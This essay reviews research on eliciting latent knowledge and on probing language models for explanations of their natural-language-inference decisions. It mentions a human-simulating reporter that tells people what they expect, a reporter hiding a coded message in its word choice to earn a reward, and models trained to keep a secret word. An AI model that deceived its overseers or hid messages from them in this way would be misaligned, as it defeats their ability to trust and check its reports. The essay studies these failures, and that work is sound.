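When several strategies fit the training data equally well, a probe could learn any of them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, examines this problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible action. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the video looks normal. The predictor may still represent the theft internally, because forecasting the video required working out what would happen.

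The researchers want to train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's own representation of the diamond into words. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner of the diamond needs the truth. If the human answers include mistakes, the simulator does better in training because it reproduces them.

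A text-generating probe is a kind of reporter. Training it on e-SNLI favours a simulator over a direct translator more strongly than training in the vault example does. In the vault's training cases, the human answer is also the correct one, so the translator and the simulator score equally well. By contrast, nobody has checked whether any e-SNLI explanation is true of DeBERTa. A direct translator for Model A would write "The hypothesis contains 'sleeping'", but e-SNLI annotators were asked for a different kind of explanation, so training would push the probe away from the true account. The best possible probe, with q(E | H) = p(E | H), is by definition a simulator of crowd workers.

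The parallel is limited because Christiano and colleagues want to know what the predictor has inferred about the world, while an explanation probe is supposed to reveal how a model reached its answer. Researchers have even fewer cases in which they can check the latter.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator, and describe how each could fail.

| Remedy | Why it might help | How it could fail |
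|---|---|---|
| Get answers from people who know more, such as the person who staged the theft | Simulating an ordinary viewer would give some wrong answers | The reporter simulates a better-informed person |
| Penalise complexity | A simulator needs a whole model of human thinking | Translating a very large predictor is even more complex |
| Penalise computation | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating people is cheap on the training questions |
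| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A simulator needs only the predicted video | The reporter recognises its own predictor and gives nonsense answers for others |
| Check answers for consistency across cases | A simulator treats each case separately | The reporter learns to pass the checks that people can apply |

The idea of penalising reporters that work with many predictors suggests a simple check for explanation probes. If a probe produced equally good explanations from the hidden states of many unrelated models, with only minor adjustments for each, it would probably be relying on the input words, which all the models preserve.

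In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited further ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but found possible failures in every main type. One type rewarded the reporter for giving answers that a second AI could use, for example to guess the predictor's activations. The reporter could earn this reward by hiding a code in its choice of words.

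Christiano and colleagues count these failures against a training method even if they are unlikely, because they want a method that will still work on much more capable systems. Their argument therefore doesn't predict what ordinary training will produce. They find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would become a translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation needed to answer them. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that the problem has a solution that works in every case.

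### Tests on models that give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested how probes behave in practice. They trained eight language models across 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the NLI dataset, Bob's answer depended only on whether the hypothesis contained a negation word such as "not" or "nobody". With Bob in the prompt, the model therefore behaved much like Model A, but with a different shortcut word.

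The researchers trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They measured how well each probe separated true from false answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, which closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores. On the NLI dataset, it closed 86%.

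The models still represented the right answer while giving a wrong one, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to extract knowledge from a model. But a probe that recovers this knowledge doesn't necessarily explain the model's answer. With Bob in the prompt, a successful probe recovers the true relation between the sentences, while the model's answer depends on a negation word, so it would be a mistake to take the probe's output as the reason for that answer.

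The experiment was a fairly easy test for the direct translator. Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on correct answers, so a simulator gained nothing by copying human mistakes. The probes were also linear and chose between only two answers, so they had little capacity to simulate a person. Even so, probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output instead of the truth. Probes based on consistency between a statement and its negation rarely did this, but they closed only 54% of the gap.

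Later studies have tried to recover other kinds of hidden knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data or prompt. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal states. In their larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the best method in every setting was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, which didn't require its internal states. *MechELK* (2026) combined probes with interventions on the hidden states, and identified the relevant knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive.

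In both secret-keeping studies, the researchers knew what the model was hiding because they had trained it to keep that secret. A similar test of explanation probes would need a model whose reasons the researchers know. They could train an NLI model to rely on the word "sleeping", train a probe on its hidden states with e-SNLI, and count how often the probe mentions the shortcut. The theory predicts that the probe would almost never mention it, because it would have seen hardly any explanations like that in training.

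## Probing experiments on frozen models

MacAvoy and Cheng's probe barely generated sentences, so it never produced a plausible but untrue explanation. The students concluded that the models they had probed were only weakly aligned with human reasoning, but their 2023 report gives more reason to suspect the probe than the models.

### How the probe worked

MacAvoy and Cheng started with a DeBERTa model already trained to label NLI pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, and gave the probe its averaged hidden states from one or more of the 13 levels. The probe was a one-layer LSTM, which keeps a running state, a list of numbers that it updates with each token. They set the starting state from DeBERTa's averaged vector and trained the LSTM to produce the crowd worker's explanation one token at a time. During training, the LSTM received the worker's previous token at each step, even if it had predicted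 a different one. When it later generated explanations, it received its own previous token instead.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on random numbers and on the hidden states of a network with DeBERTa's architecture that they had trained on SNLI without the usual pretraining on general text.

They also trained a classifier to predict the label from an explanation alone, to test whether the probe's explanations at least supported the right label. The classifier got more than 97% right on human explanations, as one would expect given e-SNLI's label leakage.

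### Results

| Hidden states given to the probe | BLEU | Loss per token | Perplexity | Explanations classified under the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 13 (best single level) | 4.38 | 10.17 | 26,108 | 38.19% |
| Levels 1 to 4 | 5.52 | 7.95 | 2,839 | 33.2% |
| Levels 5 to 8 | 4.39 | 7.96 | 2,875 | 33.1% |
| Levels 9 to 12 | 5.64 | 7.96 | 2,854 | 33.3% |
| Levels 1 to 8 | 5.78 | 8.83 | 6,850 | 33.06% |
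| All 13 levels | 5.80 | 8.11 | 3,313 | 34.62% |

The best version depended on the measure. Using all the levels gave the highest BLEU, levels 1 to 4 gave the lowest loss, and level 13 gave the most recognisable labels. On labels, only level 13 did clearly better than chance, which is about 33%.

DeBERTa computes its label from level 13, so the label is probably easiest to find there. MacAvoy and Cheng explain level 13's result differently, saying that it is the layer that chooses one of the three labels. That can't be right, because such a layer would output three numbers, and level 13 outputs 768.

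In an example presented as typical, the premise describes a woman holding a sign and the hypothesis says that she is swimming in her pool. The worker explained that a woman can't swim while holding a sign. The probe generated "The cannot The women cannot be be on". This output contains a trace of the right answer, since "cannot" is common in explanations of contradictions, but it shares no pair of neighbouring words with the worker's sentence.

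Higher BLEU didn't mean better explanations either. When MacAvoy and Cheng stacked more LSTM layers, BLEU rose considerably, but the larger probe was just overusing common words such as "is" and "a".

### A loss close to guessing

A probe that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens it chose among would have a loss of ln(50,257), or about 10.82. The level 13 probe had a loss of 10.17, so it typically gave the correct token about twice that probability.

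Someone who knew nothing about the sentence pair could get a lower loss than this. Camburu and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 12,000 words for the same explanations. Giving each word equal probability yields a loss of about 9.39, and weighting words by how common they are would reduce it much further.

A probe can have this average loss without making nearly uniform predictions if it is sometimes confidently wrong. For example, its loss would be about 10 if it gave the correct token a probability close to 1 in half of the cases and one in 500 million in the other half. MacAvoy and Cheng similarly suggest that the pretrained model's probe may have concentrated its probabilities on certain tokens.

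Their training procedure could have made this worse, because they used BLEU rather than loss to decide when to stop, and a probe can become more overconfident while its BLEU is still slowly rising. It would also matter if they measured the loss while the probe was continuing its own text, because one extra word at the start would then misalign every later word with the worker's sentence.

Some of the incoherence may also come from the sampling. To stop the probe from repeating itself, MacAvoy and Cheng tried several ways of picking words at random from its top predictions. They preferred a method that drew the words in the first half of each explanation from the top three candidates.

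### Is this evidence of weak alignment?

MacAvoy and Cheng acknowledge that their probe had to learn English and the task at the same time. This could also explain its poor output, since a probe that can't write a sentence can't produce a written explanation of reasoning, even if the hidden states contain that reasoning.

The probe's failure to write English is suspicious. The half a million short, repetitive explanations in e-SNLI should be enough to teach an LSTM the basic patterns, and Camburu and colleagues' jointly trained model reached a perplexity of 10.58 on them. Even a probe given random numbers should have learned to write something like "A man cannot sit and stand at the same time" for every item. Perplexities in the thousands suggest a problem with how the students trained or evaluated the probe, and are weak evidence about DeBERTa.

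The label scores support this. DeBERTa's own label comes from its level 13 states, so those states must contain the label. Yet the classifier recognised the right label in only 38% of the explanations the probe generated from level 13. Either the probe failed to pass on the label, or the classifier couldn't interpret such broken text. MacAvoy and Cheng say the classifier was of limited use because the outputs were so unlike human explanations.

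Averaging the hidden states may also have removed information that the probe needed. At the first level, each vector mostly represents a single word, so "a dog chases a boy" and "a boy chases a dog" have nearly the same average. The average also covers both sentences of the pair, which obscures whether a word came from the premise or the hypothesis. This distinction can decide the label, since "a man is touching a pickup truck" entails "a man is touching a truck" but not the other way round. Later levels mix in more context, so some of this information may survive averaging, but it could be hard for a small probe to extract.

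*Representation in large language models* (2025) reasonably treats the failure of *all* attempted probes as strong evidence that the information is absent, though later work could overturn it. MacAvoy and Cheng tried many settings, but nearly all used the same averaged vectors and the same kind of untrained decoder.

Their positive findings need similar caution. Both SNLI models beat the random numbers, which shows only that the hidden states hold some information about the sentences. The pretrained model also had higher BLEU and label recognition scores than the one trained from scratch, and MacAvoy and Cheng concluded that pretrained models encode human reasoning more thoroughly. But a probe can raise its BLEU just by naming the right people and objects, and pretraining may only make those easier to read from the hidden states. The pretrained model had also learned from MultiNLI, unlike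 the other model.

MacAvoy and Cheng used a weak probe because they reasonably worried that a pretrained one would "hallucinate" knowledge. Given only the words "woman", "sign" and "swimming", a fluent language model could write that nobody can swim while holding a sign, even if DeBERTa had never made that connection. They also expected a probe without pretraining to have higher selectivity.

Their probe wasn't especially small, however. With a hidden size of 1,568, the layer that scores the 50,257 possible tokens would have about 79 million weights. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by first training the LSTM on e-SNLI's explanations without the hidden states until it wrote fluently, then adding the hidden states and measuring how much the loss fell. The probe would learn how crowd workers write, but it would have much less general knowledge than a pretrained language model.

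### The missing controls

Several comparisons besides the random numbers would have made the results easier to interpret.

| Control | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The same decoder, given the raw words of the pair | Whether DeBERTa's processing adds anything to the words |
| The same decoder, given states from an untrained DeBERTa | Whether the score depends on anything the model learned |
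| A second worker's explanation, scored in the same way | The highest score one could reasonably expect |
| A simple classifier that predicts the label from the averaged states | Whether averaging preserved the label |
| Explanations shuffled among items with the same label | Whether the probe learned more than each label's usual phrasing |

The raw-word control matters because a classifier using simple word statistics can outperform a probe on hidden states. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) probed averaged vectors of 768 numbers, the same format that MacAvoy and Cheng used. On Arabic questions, the best probe was 85.7% accurate, while two classifiers that used only weighted word counts were 90.9% and 97.4% accurate.

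Researchers can make this control more demanding by choosing items on which the obvious words are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes that predicted which capabilities a user's request required. On ordinary requests, a probe of Llama 3.1 8B got every part of the prediction right 94% of the time, compared with 83% for a classifier based on word counts. On 220 deceptive requests, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the classifier's to 39%. The hidden states evidently contained something beyond the words, but the probe was much less reliable than its results on ordinary requests suggested. For NLI, researchers could use contradictions without words like "sleeping" and entailments that contain them.

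The model that MacAvoy and Cheng trained from scratch doesn't serve as an untrained control, because it had learned to do NLI. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why a truly untrained network is useful. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper's own experiment trained linear probes on BERT's averaged hidden states to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

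*p* = (1 + number of random copies that did at least as well) / (100 + 1).

Probes of the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every level, but none differed significantly from probes of copies with random weights. BERT's advantage over the copies grew at later levels, so the test may have lacked the power to detect a real difference. Comparing BERT only with guessing would have made its training seem responsible for results that random weights could nearly match.

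The human ceiling would have been easy to compute, because e-SNLI already includes extra explanations for its validation and test items. Camburu and colleagues' figure of 22.51 for agreement between workers is only a rough guide to that ceiling. The ceiling is probably higher on MacAvoy and Cheng's version of BLEU, which leaves out the longer sequences that are harder to match.

With both a floor and a ceiling, one can put a probe's score on a meaningful scale. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) does this for a different task, using a randomly initialised model as the floor and a fully retrained one as the ceiling:

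normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If an untrained DeBERTa scored a BLEU of 3 and a second worker's explanation scored 25, the probe's 5.80 would be (5.80 − 3) / (25 − 3), or about 13% of the way from floor to ceiling. Both reference values are hypothetical, because MacAvoy and Cheng measured neither.

### Perfect accuracy on confounded labels

A probe can also perform extremely well without providing any evidence about reasoning. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Induction generalises from observed cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation of some evidence.

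The 250 questions for each kind of reasoning came from a different dataset. The deductive items were logic problems from LogiQA 2.0, the inductive items were school science questions from ARC-Challenge, and the abductive items came from αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. A linear probe on layer 32 of the model's 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

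But each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, with every deductive item taken from LogiQA, for example, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the dataset. The datasets differ in subject, vocabulary and layout. αNLI items have two answer options and the others have four, so the number of options alone identifies the abductive items. Someone who used only that number and guessed between the other two kinds would be right two-thirds of the time. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3% for this comparison, which looks like an error.

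In their main test, Sahoo and colleagues removed information about format from the hidden states. They used regression to predict each hidden state from the item's dataset, its number of options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction. The probe's accuracy on what remained was about 33.5%, almost exactly chance. They concluded that format accounted for the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remained.

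The dataset and the kind of reasoning are the same variable here, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose one number in the hidden state encoded the kind of reasoning perfectly, with 0 for deduction, 5 for induction and 10 for abduction. A regression on the dataset label would predict this number exactly, and subtracting the prediction would leave 0 for every item. The probe would then fall to chance even though the model had represented all three kinds of reasoning.

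The same thing happens with real hidden states. Ordinary regression on dataset identity makes the remainders *r* average zero within each dataset. Now consider a logistic probe with all its weights at zero, which gives each of the three kinds a probability of 1/3. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights for kind *k* is

(1/3) · Σ *r*ᵢ (over all items) − Σ *r*ᵢ (over items of kind *k*) = 0 − 0 = 0.

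The loss is convex, so a point with zero gradient is the minimum, and the best linear probe ignores its input. Sahoo and colleagues used a slightly different form of regression and tested the probe on held-out items, so the averages weren't exactly zero, but the remaining differences would be mostly noise, and the method itself caused the probe's fall to chance.

Sahoo and colleagues admit that including the dataset may remove genuine signal, and they suggest that future work remove only the number of options and the response length. Their results show that the original 100% is not evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning, but the experiment provides no evidence that the model lacks them.

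They offer two further results in support of a "uniform" reasoning strategy, but neither is convincing. In one, they compared the model's written answers with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The closest description was of the intended kind 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They had said beforehand that a score significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy. With 750 items, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so by their criterion the result counts against a uniform strategy. It may be weak evidence, though, because the comparison could also have picked up differences in subject matter.

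In the other, they added a vector to the model's hidden states to push it from one kind of reasoning towards another. They tested this on at most 15 questions that the model had originally got wrong. With the vector added, it got 40.0% of them right, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random vectors of the same size. The difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.286), but a test this small could easily miss a real effect.

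Sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many simpler features, raise a similar problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to respond to reasoning. For the features that passed an initial check, they found text without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that suppressed it. These features apparently tracked wording that tends to accompany reasoning.

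### Separating reasoning from its source

A fairer version of Sahoo and colleagues' experiment would use items that differ only in the kind of reasoning. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) has suitable items, 216 abductive problems and 216 corresponding deductive ones. A deductive item might go from "all swans are white" and "these birds are swans" to "these birds are white." Its abductive counterpart would go from "all swans are white" and "these birds are white" to "these birds are swans." The words are the same, so a probe would have to detect how the sentences relate.

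Researchers can also test a probe on a dataset it was not trained on. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) did this with probes that estimated language learners' proficiency. Learners at each level had often written about set exam topics, so a probe could use the topic to predict the level. Testing on a withheld collection of texts lowers the score of a probe that relies on this shortcut, and the paper reports that the probes did not generalise. Testing probes for kinds of reasoning this way would require at least two datasets for each kind.

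Several researchers have used more careful controls to probe for NLI labels or individual steps. In *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) trained linear probes to predict the labels in SICK, an NLI dataset of about 10,000 pairs. One of the models, Olmo 3 7B, was trained almost entirely on English. A probe on its final layer reached an F1 score of 0.90 on English pairs (1 is perfect), while the model scored only 0.70 when asked directly. The gap was much larger in Japanese, where the probe scored 0.82 and the model 0.17.

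As a control, Ramos Fernandez assigned a random label to each noun and trained a second probe to predict the label of the first noun in each pair. The real probe scored 0.26 higher than this control on English, so the control scored about 0.64. In the early layers, the control did better than the real probe. The real label therefore seems to become easier to read as the model processes the pair, as we would expect if the model were computing it.

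The other model, Tiny Aya Global, had a smaller advantage over the control, mainly because its control probes scored higher. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the model represents NLI less well. *Probing via Prompting* found that scores on random labels also depend on how easily a probe can identify words from the hidden states.

The random-noun control doesn't rule out shortcuts in SICK itself. On average, the two sentences share 61% of their words in entailment pairs and 66% in contradictions, but only 36% in neutral pairs, so a probe could identify many neutral pairs from word overlap alone. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) notes that earlier researchers also found NLI models relying on overlap, so the model's hidden states could easily contain this cue. Ramos Fernandez acknowledges that the probes may have exploited such patterns. One could check by training one classifier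 on word overlap and another on the hypothesis alone.

Even a perfect label probe wouldn't distinguish a model that uses a shortcut from one that compares the two scenes, since both may represent the same label. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences in Neural NLI* (2021) probed for two facts needed to reach the label. One is how a pair of words is related, for example that hovering is a kind of flying. The other is whether the rest of the sentence lets us replace a word with a more general one. "Some birds hover" entails "some birds fly", but "no birds hover" doesn't entail "no birds fly". The control for the first probe gave each word pair a random label, and the control for the second did the same for each sentence context. Probes like these need no written explanations, but somebody has to work out in advance which steps an inference requires.

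Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, went further and tested whether models use the information. They built 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) covering all 64 types, with both true-sounding and false-sounding conclusions. Since validity and plausibility vary separately and every item has the same format, a probe can't rely on plausibility or format to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

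Like people, the models tended to accept arguments with plausible conclusions. Qwen2.5-32B correctly classified every valid argument with a plausible conclusion in the test set, but only 61% of those with an implausible one. To see why, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the hidden states for arguments the model classified as valid and subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid. They did the same for statements it classified as true or false.

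The validity and plausibility directions were quite similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction was much less similar to directions from two control tasks, which were judging whether one word was more general than another and whether a request was harmful. Adding the plausibility direction to the hidden states could change the model's judgement of validity. Across ten models, those whose validity and plausibility directions were more similar had a stronger bias towards believable conclusions.

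"Valid" and "true" are both affirmative answers, so part of the similarity could reflect a general tendency to say yes, which the control tasks don't fully test. But the experiment connects the hidden states to the model's answers, which an e-SNLI probe's score cannot do. Researchers could run a similar test on a text-generating probe once they had one that wrote coherent sentences. They could change DeBERTa's hidden states until the probe stopped mentioning that the woman was holding a sign, then check whether DeBERTa still labelled the pair a contradiction. If such changes never affected the label, the explanation would probably not describe how DeBERTa chose it.

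## Experiments that train models on human explanations

A probe leaves the model unchanged, but researchers have also trained models on human explanations and compared these models with ones trained on labels alone. If e-SNLI's explanations contain reasoning that the labels leave out, training on them should make a model better at NLI, but in most experiments the benefit was small or absent.

### The first e-SNLI models

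Camburu and colleagues tried this when they released e-SNLI in 2018, using LSTMs. In their self-explaining model, an encoder turned the two sentences into vectors, a classifier chose the label, and a one-layer LSTM wrote the explanation. They trained all of these parts together to minimise

0.6 × label loss + 0.4 × explanation loss.

They also built two models that worked in the opposite order. In each, one network generated an explanation from the sentence pair, and a separate network predicted the label from that explanation alone.

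| Model | Label accuracy | Perplexity of explanations | Explanations graded correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | – | – |
| Label first | 83.96% | 10.58 | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 8.95 | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 6.1 | 64.27% |

Learning to explain did not change the label-first model's accuracy. The explanation-first models lost more than two points of accuracy but wrote much better explanations. The models differed in more than order, because Camburu and colleagues had tuned the label-first model for label accuracy and the others for predicting explanations. The model that wrote the best explanations also had attention, which let it use the individual words of both sentences as it wrote.

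The label network was almost always right when it read human explanations, so most of its errors on generated explanations must have come from explanations that supported the wrong label. Camburu and colleagues thought the explanation-first design gave more reason to trust that a correct label came from correct reasoning. Kumar and Talukdar disagree. They argue that a network can't write an explanation of the correct label without first inferring that label, and that the label network can then infer the label from the explanation's form. If so, the explanation still justifies a label that was inferred before it was written.

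Even an explanation that got full marks could be weak. In one example, the premise describes a doctor and "her" assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is "A man is eating pb and j." The label-first model explained the contradiction with "A man is not a woman," although the assistant could be a man.

The label-first model wrote far better explanations than MacAvoy and Cheng's probe, although its LSTM was only about a third as wide. But that LSTM had the advantage of receiving the label as its first word and separate vectors for the premise and hypothesis at every step. Training could also change the encoder to make its vectors more useful to the LSTM. Training a probe must leave the encoder unchanged, because the purpose is to find out what its vectors already contain.

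Training on explanations slightly improved the encoder. Camburu and colleagues froze it and used its sentence vectors for ten other tasks, such as classifying film reviews. Compared with an encoder trained on labels alone, it did significantly better on four tasks and worse on one. On a test of recognising positive and negative opinions, for example, accuracy rose only from 88.46% to 88.78%. As a control, they trained another model to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of explaining the label. Its encoder did significantly worse than the labels-only encoder on six tasks and better on two, so simply learning to generate text doesn't account for the gains.

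### When could an explanation help?

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) distinguished three uses of explanations in training. A model can learn to write them, read them as extra input, or have its learning constrained by them, for instance when they mark which words should matter. Hase and Bansal noted that earlier studies that trained models to write natural-language explanations had found no gain in accuracy, so they tested explanations as input.

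Reading the explanation of a test item would be cheating, since it usually reveals the label. Hase and Bansal instead had the model search the training set for explanations of *other* items and read those alongside the new one. They first tried this on an artificial task where they knew the explanations were useful. Each item was a sequence of numbers such as

962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40, 99, …

The first number, 962, is a code that stands for two pairs of numbers, (80, 40) and (17, 27). The 1 after it means that the label depends on the first pair, so the label is 1 if the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation lists the four numbers that 962 stands for. The training set had 500 such codes, with ten sequences for each, so an explanation of one sequence also applied to nine others.

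A model trained on 5,000 items got less than 65% right without explanations and more than 98% right when it could look them up. Training on 50,000 items without explanations raised accuracy to only 87%. Adding explanations can therefore improve accuracy more than adding labeled items.

On e-SNLI, the same method made no significant difference with any amount of training data. With all 549,367 items, accuracy was 91.06% without explanations and 91.41% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.44 to 1.14 points, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. Without explanations, going from 5,000 labelled items to the full set raised accuracy by more than six points.

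Hase and Bansal list six conditions for their method to work and suspect that e-SNLI fails at least one, but can't say which. Two seem especially doubtful to me for NLI's everyday content: that the explanation tells the model something it couldn't easily infer, and that the explanation applies to other items.

In e-SNLI, the explanation for one neutral pair about a baby with a guitar is "Not all babies are blonde." A pretrained model probably has that information already, and few other items depend on it.

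Hase and Bansal also used the artificial task to test whether explanations steer a model away from shortcuts. They made the irrelevant pair of numbers agree with the relevant pair throughout training, then removed that agreement in the test. The explanations didn't get the model to use the relevant pair, and accuracy was only about 75%. Explanations that listed *only* the relevant pair also failed, even when the two pairs were unrelated in training. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets such an explanation as a person would, as an instruction to count the listed numbers.

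### Explanations that give away the answer

In other experiments, explanations seem to help a great deal. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, gave models the human explanation of each item they had to label. They used five corpora, including e-SNLI, two versions of CoS-E, and ECQA, which has longer explanations for the same kind of everyday-knowledge question as CoS-E. The table gives the accuracy of one of their models, T5-base.

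| Corpus | No explanations | Explanations only at test time | Explanations in training and at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% |
| CoS-E (version 1.11) | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% |

The 98.1% for e-SNLI is probably due mostly to label leakage, since Camburu and colleagues' classifier got 96.83% from the explanations alone. Hase and Bansal had warned that a person who has to explain each test item has in effect labelled it.

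Yao and colleagues also found that models trained with explanations on CoS-E and ECQA did worse than ordinary models when tested without explanations. Training on more items with explanations didn't significantly improve performance either. They concluded that the models had learned to read answers off the explanations rather than learning the knowledge in them.

When T5 learned to write explanations along with its answers, accuracy fell from 69.5% to 64.6% on the older version of CoS-E and from 57.2% to 51.3% on ECQA.

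The 67.6% result is odder because a model that had never seen explanations in training got much worse at NLI when it received correct ones. Most of the drop was on neutral items, where accuracy fell by more than 40 points. Yao and colleagues suspect that negations such as "does not imply" misled the model, but they left testing this to later work.

They score each corpus by adding the two changes in accuracy. For e-SNLI this gives

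(0.981 − 0.907) + (0.676 − 0.907) = −0.157,

which ranks it below both versions of CoS-E, despite the hundreds of meaningless explanations in CoS-E. The score is a poor guide to quality, because it favours corpora for tasks that the model finds hard. With a starting accuracy of 90.7%, e-SNLI could gain at most 0.093 from the first term, while CoS-E could gain 0.392.

### Do explanations discourage shortcuts?

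Explanations might improve how a model reaches its answers without raising its overall accuracy. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained more than 700 models to test this. They compared models that output only a label with models that output a label followed by an explanation, using six pretrained models and between 1,000 and 100,000 e-SNLI items. They avoided the default version of T5 because its training data already included all of SNLI.

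To measure reliance on shortcuts, they found features that go with a particular label in SNLI's training set. For example, the word "nobody" goes with contradiction, and a high overlap in words between premise and hypothesis goes with entailment. They then collected 333 "hard" test items on which such features point to the wrong label, and 76 "easy" ones on which the features point to the right label. They also used test sets that other researchers had designed to detect reliance on shortcuts.

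Learning to explain made the BART and GPT-2 models less reliant on shortcuts when there was little training data, but with more data it made most models more reliant on them by at least some measures. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones of the same family, and the T5 results were mixed. The pattern was similar but less consistent on everyday-knowledge questions.

Ross and colleagues also checked whether the content of the explanations mattered, by shuffling them so that they no longer matched their items. These are the results for BART-large with 1,000 training items:

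| Test | Labels only | Change with real explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SNLI test set | 84.62% | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| Hard items | 73.82% | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| Items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 73.68% | +1.56 | −1.81 |

The content of the explanations evidently matters, at least when labels are scarce, but it's less clear which part of the content matters. If the shuffling mixed explanations from different labels, many items would have received an explanation for the wrong label, which could by itself hurt performance. Shuffling only within each label would avoid this problem.

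The type of explanation also affected accuracy. ECQA has separate explanations of why the right answer is right and why the others are wrong. With 1,000 training items, explanations of the right answer raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of the wrong answers lowered it by 4.1. Shortening the wrong-answer explanations didn't remove the harm.

### Explanations written by models

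e-SNLI also became training data for large language models. In 2022, Google researchers included it among the reasoning datasets in Flan, a large mixture of tasks phrased as instructions. It was a small part of that mixture, so the performance of models trained on Flan can't show what e-SNLI's explanations contributed.

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) used explanations written by a language model instead of by people. They gave PaLM (540 billion parameters) about ten worked examples per task and had it explain the training items. They then trained a T5 model (220 million parameters) on two separate tasks, predicting the label and writing PaLM's explanation. After training, the small model only had to output the label.

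Adding explanations to the labels raised accuracy on e-SNLI from 88.38% to 89.51%, and on ANLI, a harder NLI dataset, from 43.58% to 49.58%. A model trained with explanations on an eighth of e-SNLI also did better than one trained on all of it with labels alone. Explanations from a smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, helped less.

The training method mattered as much as the explanations. When Hsieh and colleagues had T5 write the explanation and label as one continuous text, the gain on e-SNLI shrank to half a point and the gain on ANLI disappeared. This may partly explain why earlier attempts with human explanations failed.

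Hsieh and colleagues' main experiments compare PaLM's explanations with no explanations, not with e-SNLI's human ones, and the earlier studies used different models and methods. The results therefore don't show that PaLM's explanations are better teaching material than the crowd workers'. A fair test would train the same T5 model in the same way on both sets. PaLM's explanations might well produce better results, since they contain some of what a much larger model has learned. Being more useful for training would not make them a better record of human reasoning.

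### Training on answers alone

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason at length without imitating worked examples in its final training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained it by rewarding correct answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, gives the details. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with some reasoning and a final answer. A program gave a reward *r* of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a separate reward for following the required format. Training then made a response more or less likely according to how it compared with the other 15:

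*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct response then gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, regardless of the content of its reasoning.

R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives.

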